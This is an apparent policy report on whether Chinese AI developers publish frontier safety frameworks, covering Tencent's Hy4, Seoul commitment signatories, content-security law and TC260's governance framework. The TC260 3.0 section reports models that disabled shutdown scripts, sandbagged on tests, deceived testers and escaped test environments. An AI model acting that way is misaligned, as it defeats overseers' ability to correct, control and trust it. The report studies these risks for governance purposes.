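Of the other eight developers, Tencent made the most visible recent move. When it launched its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026, it promised a system card (a longer kind of model card) and "more responsible" open release with particular attention to cyber and biological risks, according to 每日经济新闻's *腾讯混元发布Hy4大模型* (2026). It also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to make misuse harder, Chang reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026).

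Limiting the training data is one of the few safeguards that suit these companies' open-weight releases because, unlike guardrails, a gap in the model's knowledge remains when others download the weights. The protection is partial, since a capable attacker can train the missing material back in. Leaving out this material may also make the model less useful to people who defend computer systems.

The weights and the system card followed on 20 November. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元Hy4正式开源，覆盖四大开源社区* (2026) reports that the card covers the safety evaluation's methods and results and the known risks. Developers could therefore read about the risks as soon as they could download the model, unlike with most releases in SemiAnalysis's count. The hosted version had been available for 16 days before its users got the same information.

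Tencent said that the card continued its practice of publishing safety evaluations alongside its models. This seems inconsistent with SemiAnalysis's figures, which show 11 results for 540 releases by Tencent and three other large companies combined. Tencent may have meant only its recent Hy series. But *Hy4 Preview*, the model card for the early version that Tencent released openly in August 2026, singled out two known issues, which were that the model reasoned for too long on complex tasks and checked its own work too often. "We would rather ship early and hear what breaks," the company wrote. This approach is sensible for ordinary software bugs but poor for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

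The preview also showed why a rule covering future models would be useful. Tencent announced that the model had helped develop itself by proposing training methods, running experiments and using the results in the next round. The company presented this as an achievement, calling it "an early-stage recursive self-improvement loop". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want developers to test for the ability to automate AI research, among others, because it could speed up progress beyond people's ability to control it. The loop may be harmless at this stage, but Tencent is not known to have published how far it could go before the company would stop and reconsider.

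Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun came close to the subject on 15 September, when he told a government-backed cybersecurity forum in Jinan that "the stronger the model, the heavier the safety responsibility" (China Science Daily, *腾讯朱殿君*, 2026). He said Tencent isolates its training data to prevent leaks, protects users' privacy while a model is running, and screens its applications' inputs and outputs. For agents, the company uses sandboxes (closed-off environments), item-by-item permissions and audit trails.

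These are serious engineering measures, and the limits on agents would help against some accidents. But in this account, the measures did not change as models became more capable. His opening line seems to call for such changes, and a capability threshold would make them a rule.

Tencent's disclosures therefore don't amount to a framework. The system card covers one model, the limit on training data is one safeguard, and neither is known to commit the company to anything when it builds Hy5. They would be a decent starting point, because Tencent has already named two severe risks and chosen a protection against at least one of them. A framework would also need thresholds and a rule about who may approve a release.

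### Alibaba, Moonshot and the remaining developers

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Alibaba and Moonshot, like Tencent, had recently disclosed measures against misuse. Tencent's measures do not amount to a framework, and neither do Alibaba's and Moonshot's unless those two companies have also published thresholds and a rule for approving releases.

The Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with a two-layered approach to safety, in which the Qwen team works on the models and a separate security team works across the whole group. These teams could run a framework without much reorganisation, but the Institute found no published governance structure showing which team could stop a release.

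Much less is on record for MiniMax, StepFun, ByteDance and Baidu. MiniMax, ByteDance and Baidu may have been among the 18 unnamed companies that described their safety practices to CAICT in July 2025, but those entries were too general to show how any one company treats severe risks. StepFun had not signed the commitments behind that exercise. The evidence does not show whether these four companies test for severe risks in private or not at all.

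This distinction helps explain why the frameworks are missing. A company that already runs the tests needs only a reason to publish, which pressure from customers or regulators might provide, while one that doesn't would first have to hire specialists, build the tests and accept that the results might delay a launch. At least by late 2026, DeepSeek looked like a company that already ran the tests, and Tencent had begun to look like one.

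Outside testing can tell the public something about how dangerous a model is even if its developer publishes nothing. Concordia AI included Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its DeepSeek assessment for comparison, and it also runs a platform that monitors misuse and loss-of-control risks across frontier models. Open weights make such testing easier, since anyone with enough computing power can examine the model without the company's permission. ByteDance has kept its flagship models on its own servers, so outsiders can test them only with whatever guardrails the company runs and need its help to test the models without them.

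## The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed in February 2025. All three thereby promised to publish a frontier safety framework, but no reviewer has found one from any of them. DeepSeek, the only leading Chinese developer that has published a framework, had not promised to do so.

### Who signed and what was due

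Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory for almost nine months. On 7 February 2025, the British government added MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. The Paris summit, the deadline for publishing safety frameworks, opened three days later.

| Company | Joined the list | Time left before the deadline | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
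| Zhipu | 21 May 2024 | Almost nine months | None by June 2026, by its own account |
| MiniMax | 7 February 2025 | Three days | None on METR's list of December 2025 |
| 01.AI | 7 February 2025 | Three days | None on METR's list of December 2025 |

A weekend was too little time for MiniMax or 01.AI to write a framework, but with as much time as Zhipu had, they would have owed one by about the end of October 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR published that December, lists neither company. Since signing, MiniMax has continued to release new models, which a framework would have covered.

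Nvidia and Magic, which joined on the same day, are both on METR's list. This may not be a clean comparison between American and Chinese companies, because either American company may have written its document before it signed. Nvidia's document has no thresholds, so MiniMax could have matched it with a fairly basic one.

01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, is not one of the nine leading developers. It could argue with some justification that it has no frontier model and so does not need to publish a framework. That argument is weaker for Zhipu, whose GLM 5.3 was among the few models that Concordia AI compared with DeepSeek's flagship.

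MLex also reported that Alibaba and Tencent had backed two of the signatories, Zhipu and MiniMax. Alibaba and Tencent did not sign the commitments themselves.

### Zhipu's survey answers

Zhipu's position is the best documented of the three because it answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. It chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)" to describe the state of its framework. The Institute wrote that answer, so the "yet" is weak evidence that Zhipu plans to publish one. Zhipu added no date or explanation.

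However, the Future of Life Institute recorded Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress, in an evidence sheet for the 2025 index. This was probably a mistake, since METR's December 2025 list contains nothing from Zhipu and the company itself reported no published framework a few months later. Zhipu may have counted an internal document, or the domestic commitments, as its framework.

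The Future of Life Institute also asked companies whether they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) controllable, safe and beneficial. AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Zhipu replied that it had an internal plan but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions".

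Strictly, this explains only why Zhipu has not published its plan for AGI. A company could give the same reason for not publishing a framework, but it would be a poor one, because other developers face the same uncertainty and revise their documents as they learn. Google's framework had reached version 3.1 by April 2026, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had reached version 3.2. A company can also write a framework before it knows how to control AGI. The framework requires it to decide at what point it would stop for lack of a solution, and that decision matters more when the solutions are uncertain.

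Zhipu does benefit in one way from not publishing a framework. The Institute's reviewers caught Anthropic and others weakening promises they had published, but outsiders have no framework from Zhipu to check for such changes.

### Signs of an internal framework

Some of Zhipu's other answers suggest that it has parts of a framework in writing. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has a formal policy of promptly notifying a regulator if safety tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The Institute defined this threshold as the level of risk at which the company's own safety framework bars deployment. OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body.

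Zhipu also reported formal risk management for models its own staff use. The rules cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and a model's awareness of its own situation. They are less strict than its rules for public releases, which implies that such rules exist. The company keeps records of internal use for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity.

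Taken literally, these answers mean that Zhipu has set a level of risk at which it would not release a model, but it chose them from a prepared list and supplied no documents. It may have been thinking of its legal duty to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, the only kind of government notification the Institute listed for Zhipu elsewhere in the index. An internal threshold is plausible but unproven, and outsiders can't tell which risks it would cover.

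The answers on emergencies were the most impressive. Zhipu selected all five measures on the Institute's list:

- It can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and tested this within the past year.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off particular abilities, such as web browsing, and tested this too.
- It held at least one live emergency drill in the past year.
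- It has a written response plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
- It has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

OpenAI answered the same question with an example: it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding the update overly flattering. Zhipu gave no example, so its claims are harder to check.

If the answers are accurate, Zhipu is well prepared for an accident with a model on its own servers. Its preparations are much less useful for downloaded copies of its open-weight models. Testing before release matters more for those copies, and Zhipu's answers about testing were weaker.

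### Zhipu's testing and research

Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable public model for dangerous capabilities before release. The four other companies that answered the survey (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all done so. Zhipu's lack of independent testing does not break the Seoul commitments, which ask signatories only to explain how outsiders are involved in assessing risk, "if at all".

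Zhipu did report running one demanding test, in which it trained the model before release to do well at potentially dangerous tasks, to see how capable someone else could make it at them. This is a sensible test for a company that releases weights, but Zhipu ran it only for deception and autonomous behaviour. It did not run it for biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, which a malicious user would have the clearest reason to train a model for. OpenAI said it had run such tests on the biological and cyber capabilities of gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

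Zhipu's Safety Center has at least ten technical staff. The company described their work as immediate product safety, such as building filters and preventing jailbreaks, and listed no team for longer-term research. This fits the Institute's count of technical papers relevant to extreme risks, which included none from Zhipu up to the end of May 2026.

Zhipu's leaders nevertheless take extreme risks seriously in public. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. No leader of the other eight companies in the index had signed it. Zhang's support for a ban is not necessarily inconsistent with the missing framework, because a ban would also stop Zhipu's competitors, while a framework would restrain only Zhipu.

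### Comparison with companies that signed only at home

Two of the nine leading developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, signed both the Seoul commitments and the domestic ones. Five others, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, signed only the domestic commitments. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax is known to have published a framework, but one of the other five has.

It might still have gone with more disclosure. The Future of Life Institute described Zhipu as "more transparent than its Chinese peers", but the difference is smaller than this suggests:

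| | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Framework | None by June 2026 | None by June 2026 | Summary published December 2026 |
| 2026 survey | Answered | Not answered | Not answered |
| Technical papers relevant to extreme risks, to May 2026 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Instructions that steer the deployed model | Not published | Not published | Not published |
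| Detailed specification of intended behaviour | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Zhipu's clearest lead over the companies that did not sign is its survey response, without which the public would know little about its emergency plans or its lack of outside testing. But Alibaba, which did not sign the commitments, published more relevant research, and the reviewers gave the two companies the same grade for information sharing. By the end of 2026, DeepSeek had also released the results of an outside assessment it had commissioned, and Tencent had published a system card for Hy4. MiniMax, the other Seoul signatory, is not known to have disclosed more than these companies.

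The comparison is limited because it includes only two Seoul signatories, and one of them accounts for all the extra disclosure. Companies also chose whether to sign. One that cared about its standing abroad would be more likely both to sign the pledge and to answer a foreign nonprofit's questions, even if the pledge itself changed nothing.

Zhipu's case shows that signing the commitments does not reliably lead a company to publish a framework. Signing may still have had some effect, but nobody knows what Zhipu would have disclosed otherwise.

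### Mistral and the other signatories without a framework

Mistral, the French developer, signed the Seoul commitments on the same day as Zhipu and also had no published framework in June 2026. Like Zhipu, it releases many of its models as open weights. But it does not have to satisfy Chinese regulators on political content, and the wishes of the Chinese state are not a plausible explanation for its lack of a framework.

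Mistral arguably had more reason to publish. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute uses as a benchmark for frameworks. Under the code's safety chapter, companies set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, keep a framework up to date and report to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may have given that office material that the public has not seen, but this would not fulfil its Seoul promise to publish a framework.

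The leaders of Mistral and Zhipu hold very different views on extreme risks. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about them "distraction tactics" and argued that some large companies exaggerate them to win regulation that shuts out smaller competitors. He has also said there is little scientific evidence that language models could help people make biological weapons. These views give him little reason to write a framework, though they make it odd that Mistral promised one. Zhang's public position is close to the opposite, yet Zhipu didn't produce a framework either. A leader's concern about extreme risks doesn't seem to be enough to make a company write one.

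Mistral shows that a company can break the promise without any Chinese cause. It does not show that being Chinese makes no difference. For that, it helps to look at all 20 signatories, using METR's list of December 2025:

| Signatories | Total | With a published framework | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 11 | 9 | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Chinese | 3 | 0 | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Other countries | 6 | 3 | Mistral, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute |
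| All | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Eight of the 20 signatories have no framework, including all three Chinese companies. The probability of this happening by chance is about one in 20, which looks like fair evidence of a Chinese pattern.

Most of the contrast, however, is between American companies and everyone else. Six of the nine signatories from outside the United States had no framework. If those six were chosen at random from the nine, the chance that they would include all three Chinese companies is about one in four. The numbers are too small to rule out a specifically Chinese cause, but they are only weak evidence for one.

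Outside China, too, a company's home country does not determine whether it has published a framework. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates each had two signatories, and in each country only one had published a framework.

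## How content-security law shapes what developers test and publish

Content-security law is an obvious candidate if the missing frameworks have a cause specific to China. Regulators check the content that an AI service shows the public, and developers build their safety work around passing that check. They must test for political, discriminatory and otherwise illegal content, but testing whether a model would help with biological weapons or cyberattacks is voluntary. The legal texts support this explanation well for what developers test but less well for what they publish, because companies don't have to publish their content test results either.

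### The 2023 Interim Measures

The basic rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, whether through a chatbot or an API.

Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and exclude content such as incitement to subversion or separatism. They must also guard against discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and work to make their output more accurate. The Measures treat the provider as the producer of the content, so the company is legally responsible if its chatbot gives a banned answer. Zou and Zhang, scholars of law and journalism, identify the safety and security of information content as a particular concern of the Measures.

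Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, under rules first written for recommendation algorithms. In practice, public chatbots go through this process. Yu reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk in early 2024 that the Cyberspace Administration of China had approved 40 models and applications for commercial use.

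Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation. The Measures do not mention frontier safety frameworks and set no penalty for lacking one.

### The tests in the national standard

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, explains how to assess a service, which the Measures don't do. It is the standard that China Media Project compared with Commitment II, though the agencies issued it on 25 April 2025, not in March. It took effect on 1 November.

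Its 31 risks fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failures in services with higher safety needs, such as medical information: grossly inaccurate answers, and answers too unreliable to help

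The main tests are as follows.

| What the assessor checks | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | None | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | None | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
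| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The questions in the last row keep a model from passing by refusing everything. They cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't just block every sensitive topic.

Tech Jacks Solutions, an online guide to AI compliance, lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. The question-bank sizes come from an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90% pass mark is in the main text. But the standard is meant to support filing, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

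A 90% average is a reasonable target for offensive or illegal text, where one bad answer does limited harm, but a poor one for severe risks. A 2,000-question bank needs only 50 questions, or 2.5%, on each kind of political or discriminatory content. A model could fail all 50 of one kind and still pass if it did well on the rest. By contrast, a single dangerous ability is enough to trigger a capability threshold.

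*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in 2024 by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for these severe risks, and the 2025 standard omits the advice.

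The committee may have thought that general advice did not belong in a standard that assessors mark as met or not met, and it has covered such risks in separate, voluntary guidance. But the omission removed the most obvious place to add a dangerous-capability evaluation. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax all helped draft the 2025 standard, so they almost certainly knew what it tests.

### Taking a new chatbot through filing

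A hypothetical company wants to offer a new chatbot to the Chinese public. Combining the 2023 Measures, TC260's 2024 instructions, the 2025 standard and the ethics rules of 2026 gives roughly this sequence:

1. The company's staff sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". They filter what remains.
2. Staff, or an outside assessor the company hires, run the trained model through the question banks.
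3. An ethics committee reviews the project. Outside experts probably review it too, because the 2026 rules require this for systems that can mobilise public opinion.
4. The company writes an assessment report that marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable. If it did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people in charge of the safety and legal parts must sign.
5. The company submits the report with its filing. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* adds that it must include proof of the ethics review. The authorities can ask for explanations and technical help, but neither the Measures nor TC260's instructions set out which tests they run themselves.
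6. After launch, the company labels generated content, monitors what users enter, handles complaints and repeats its assessment after important updates.

Neither the Measures nor the standard requires a dangerous-capability evaluation at any of these steps. The closest test is in step 2, where the bank of questions the model should refuse could include a request for help with a nerve agent, perhaps under the catch-all category of content prohibited by law. Like DeepSeek's published tests of R1, that test would measure whether the model refuses, not whether it is capable of helping.

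The question is more likely to come up in the ethics review in step 3. MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a draft of the rules, requires committees to confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives, according to a note by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A conscientious committee could reasonably ask for a biology test on that basis, but it could also approve an ordinary chatbot without one.

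The procedure already has much of the structure of a frontier safety framework. It lists risks, sets pass marks, prescribes safeguards and specifies who must sign. A regulator could add severe risks without creating a new process, though the results would still go to the authorities and not to the public. Missing a pass mark also doesn't trigger an automatic halt, because TC260's instructions let a company report that it only partly meets the requirements and explain how it plans to fix the rest.

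### Whether open weights count as a service

Only publishing open weights probably falls outside these rules. The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI but have not provided a service to the public in mainland China. Their definition of a provider includes companies that offer access through an API but does not mention downloadable files. A developer that only uploads weights therefore has a good argument that it provides no service, though the text does not settle the point.

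Most leading developers also run a chatbot or an API, and the rules cover those services. They also cover any other company that downloads the weights and builds a public service on them. In 2024, TC260 instructed such companies to use a foundation model that had already gone through filing. An open-weight developer that wants Chinese businesses to build on its model therefore has a commercial reason to file it.

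The 2025 standard applies its 90% pass mark to the model's output before any filtering, so safety training in the weights that people download counts towards the result. But the tests assume that nobody has altered the model. The standard's rules for models that run on a user's own device have the same limitation, because they call for keyword filters, safety logs and updates through official channels, none of which a developer can enforce once someone has downloaded the weights.

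Yu found signs of this gap when she put political questions to four Chinese models. The versions of Baichuan and Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, sometimes gave more liberal answers than those on Chinese platforms. DeepSeek's answers followed the official line in both places. The test was small and is now old, and answers varied with the language and between attempts.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have argued that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models and track their spread. In their paper, which Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported on in spring 2026, they proposed a permanent centre to do both. They did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

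### The rules added in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since written rules that cover more than the content of answers, but they still assign extra duties mainly based on what a service does and whom it reaches.

| Rules | Date | What brings a company under them |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling standard | In force 1 September 2025 | Producing AI-generated content |
| Ethics review measures | Issued 20 March 2026 | AI work that may pose ethical risks, with expert review for listed activities |
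| Measures on human-like interaction | In force 15 July 2026 | Offering continuing emotional interaction, with reassessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

The labelling standard is mandatory, unlike the standard on safety tests. It specifies visible labels, hidden metadata and the placement of watermarks.

The rules on AI companions are the most detailed. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists a ban on offering minors virtual partners or family members, reminders after every two hours of continuous use, and a duty to intervene if a user seems suicidal. Providers must assess safety before launch and send the report to the provincial internet regulator. Fines can reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation harms someone's life or health.

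The main document on AI agents dates from May 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it a set of "implementation guidelines", so it is guidance rather than a binding rule. AppSec Adventures (2026) describes it as proposing stricter filing and testing in sectors such as finance and healthcare. According to the newsletter techieray, an amended Cybersecurity Law has also included AI governance duties since January 2026.

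SemiAnalysis found that none of China's binding rules bases duties on a model's computing power or capability. The rules in the table fit that finding, with one partial exception. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* reports that expert review is mandatory for highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at stake. Autonomy is a kind of capability, but the duty also depends on where the company uses the system, so the same model could be exempt if used in an office.

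These rules would be an odd way to catch the most dangerous models. A companion app built on a small, weak model needs a new safety assessment when it reaches 100,000 monthly users. The companion rules exclude work assistants, so they don't cover a far more capable coding assistant, and its ability to find software flaws triggers no special duty under the 2023 Measures.

### How well the law explains the missing frameworks

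The best evidence for this explanation is that Chinese developers test much as one would expect from the rules. According to Concordia AI, CAICT observed in late 2025 that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. The misuse concerns listed in DeepSeek's statement on its training methods also closely match the duties in the Interim Measures.

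People inside the industry describe a similar attitude. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects observations from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In it, Graylin concludes that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own, and that Chinese authorities remain focused on information security and content. His conclusion is hard to check because he relied on conversations with people he did not name, but it agrees with the texts.

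The rules explain what developers test better than what they publish. Service providers must tell the public about a service's suitable uses and limitations, and give a summary of its models and algorithms, but neither the Measures nor the standard requires them to publish test results. That may be why SemiAnalysis found so few published results. Some of the models it counted predate the rules or never became public services in China, but many companies must have run content tests for filing and not published the results.

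Companies may therefore have learned from the law to treat safety evidence as something they must give the regulator. A company that thinks this way could run dangerous-capability evaluations and still see no reason to publish a framework.

But the lack of a legal duty can't be the whole explanation, because American developers published frameworks before any law required them to. DeepSeek published its policy under the same content rules as the other eight Chinese developers. Those rules also can't explain why Mistral and several other foreign signatories of the Seoul commitments had no framework.

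### Whether content compliance displaces frontier testing

A defender of the explanation can reply that the American companies had more freedom to choose. Chinese developers must first satisfy the content rules, which take up staff and management attention that frontier testing would need. On this view, the law discourages frameworks even though it doesn't forbid them.

Complying with the standard takes substantial work. Under its reference methods, a company maintains a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updating it weekly and its question banks monthly. It also trains and examines the people who label its data, has a second person review their safety labels, and employs enough monitors for the size of the service. Yu noted that by early 2024 DeepSeek had set up a group of twenty people to write safety test cases. Zhipu's safety centre also concentrates on immediate product safety.

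These examples show where some of the staff went, but not that the companies would have assigned them to frontier risks without the content rules. Some of their skills, such as writing adversarial questions and automating tests, would carry over to frontier-risk testing. That testing also requires expertise in pathogens, which content-security work does not provide, so a company would need to hire different people in any case.

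Graylin and colleagues provide the most direct support for the reply. Developers told Graylin that they found the existing rules burdensome, and several argued that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners on safety. But they were arguing for looser American controls on chips, which gave them a reason to stress the shortage, and their complaint was more about computing power than content rules.

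The cost of testing is a smaller obstacle for the largest companies than for start-ups. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that dangerous-capability testing might cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million, or a thousandth of a $25 billion training run. For a company spending $250 million on a model, the same sum would be a tenth. People at AI labs told the author that most of the burden would come from complexity and personnel. Complying with content rules could add to that burden.

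SemiAnalysis found that Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu disclosed less than the start-ups, which suggests that a shortage of staff is not the main problem. The large companies may run more consumer services and so have more content to police, which would explain some of the gap, but they also have far more people to do it.

A company can also pay for tests it lacks the staff to run, as DeepSeek did when it commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro. Management attention is harder to get from outside, and Graylin's account of labs that treat safety as a compliance task suggests that the content rules crowd out frontier work mainly by taking up that attention.

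## What the Chinese state has asked of developers on frontier risks

Chinese officials have written a good deal about frontier risks, but almost entirely in non-binding documents. A second explanation for the missing frameworks may therefore be that companies expect the state to define frontier safety and prefer to tell it about dangerous models in private. Publishing a policy would then bring them little benefit, and could prove awkward if the government later chose a different threshold from theirs.

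Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing who heads a university institute on AI governance, has explained that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming. It relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government" (quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) wrote that developers are in regular informal contact with regulators. He expected a company with a dangerously capable model to seek informal approval before releasing it.

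That last part is a forecast, but it fits Zhipu's survey answers about notifying a regulator and keeping round-the-clock contacts in government agencies.

### Three versions of TC260's framework

The state's fullest account of AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It surveys risks and remedies for the whole industry, from biased data to faulty robots. Unlike the frontier safety frameworks that Google and OpenAI publish, it contains no commitments by any company.

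TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI safety governance framework on 9 September 2024. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English copy from a European standards office in China, it was meant to carry out a Chinese diplomatic initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The committee already warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. It said less about open models, mainly that flaws in a foundation model could pass to the models built on it.

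Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reported that leading companies had helped draft it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) called it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that extremists might gain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

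TC260's remedies were uneven. For weapons, it proposed keeping sensitive material out of the training data, as Tencent later did with cybersecurity data for Hy4. For loss of control, it wanted people to keep the final decision and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. For open models, it offered only one sentence, on assessing more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Sheehan and Singer did not list deception by models among the main changes.

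TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, released on 14 September 2026, warns that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers and hide their true capabilities. It cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately underperformed once they recognised a test. Some models trying to raise their scores had broken out of the test environment and into real systems.

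TC260 also observes that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether its development could outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. Much of this resembles what American developers say about frontier risks.

TC260 now acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that the developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because the developer designs the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders struggle to audit. This criticism is a good argument for publishing a frontier safety framework.

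TC260 grades risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and its "level of intelligence". The last factor could become a capability threshold if a regulator attached a number and a consequence to it. For now, the committee seems more interested in agents. Version 3.0 has an appendix of about nine pages on managing agents' risks, compared with about two pages of guidance for model developers.

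### How far the framework binds companies

None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick (标尺) when they supervise a company (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He added that companies that follow it voluntarily should earn more trust from customers.

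Chinese companies have reason to take the framework seriously, because TC260 also writes standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to put the framework into practice, and a mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect within a year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks.

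Work on the passages about frontier risks has moved more slowly. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. At its first meeting, its chairman, Zhou Bowen, called for anticipating frontier risks. *AI Safety in China* listed risk grading, agents, guardrails, personal data and services that imitate human companions among TC260's priorities for the year. None of these specifically concerned biological weapons or when a company should withhold a model.

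Companies can also influence the framework without publishing anything of their own. TC260 thanked Alibaba and Huawei in version 2.0, so at least Alibaba was almost certainly aware of the state's concerns. A company that helps write national guidance may feel that it has already contributed.

The plans for checking compliance also direct the evidence to assessors and regulators. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio website, quotes an official researcher, Li Yangchun, on a system that combines companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. The report includes oversight by society in the system, but the public can't oversee much if it never sees the assessments.

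Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, told the broadcaster that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. These problems are more familiar than the risk of a model helping someone make a pathogen.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the research institute that drafted the domestic commitments, tests models. In July 2025 it released ratings for 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family.

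| Risk rating | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

ChinAI reported that CAICT kept most of the results anonymous, so customers could learn that two of the 15 models were high-risk but not which ones to avoid. Only four models were rated better than medium risk, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were medium or high risk. The same reasoning does not show whether any models from DeepSeek or Zhipu were medium or high risk.

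The ratings come from tests of how safe the models were for coding, so "high risk" doesn't mean that a model could help cause a catastrophe. CAICT's other main results from 2025 concerned hallucination, or made-up answers. Earlier rounds covered less conventional topics, such as "Appeal for power", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

The institute and Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before answering and found sensitive material in 6% of cases, which the institute called a new kind of content-security risk. The institute also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often when testers tried to induce it.

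In February 2026 CAICT published a second version of its safety benchmark, which added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. If CAICT ran all these tests on every leading model and published the results for each by name, the public would learn more about severe risks than it does from most companies' model cards.

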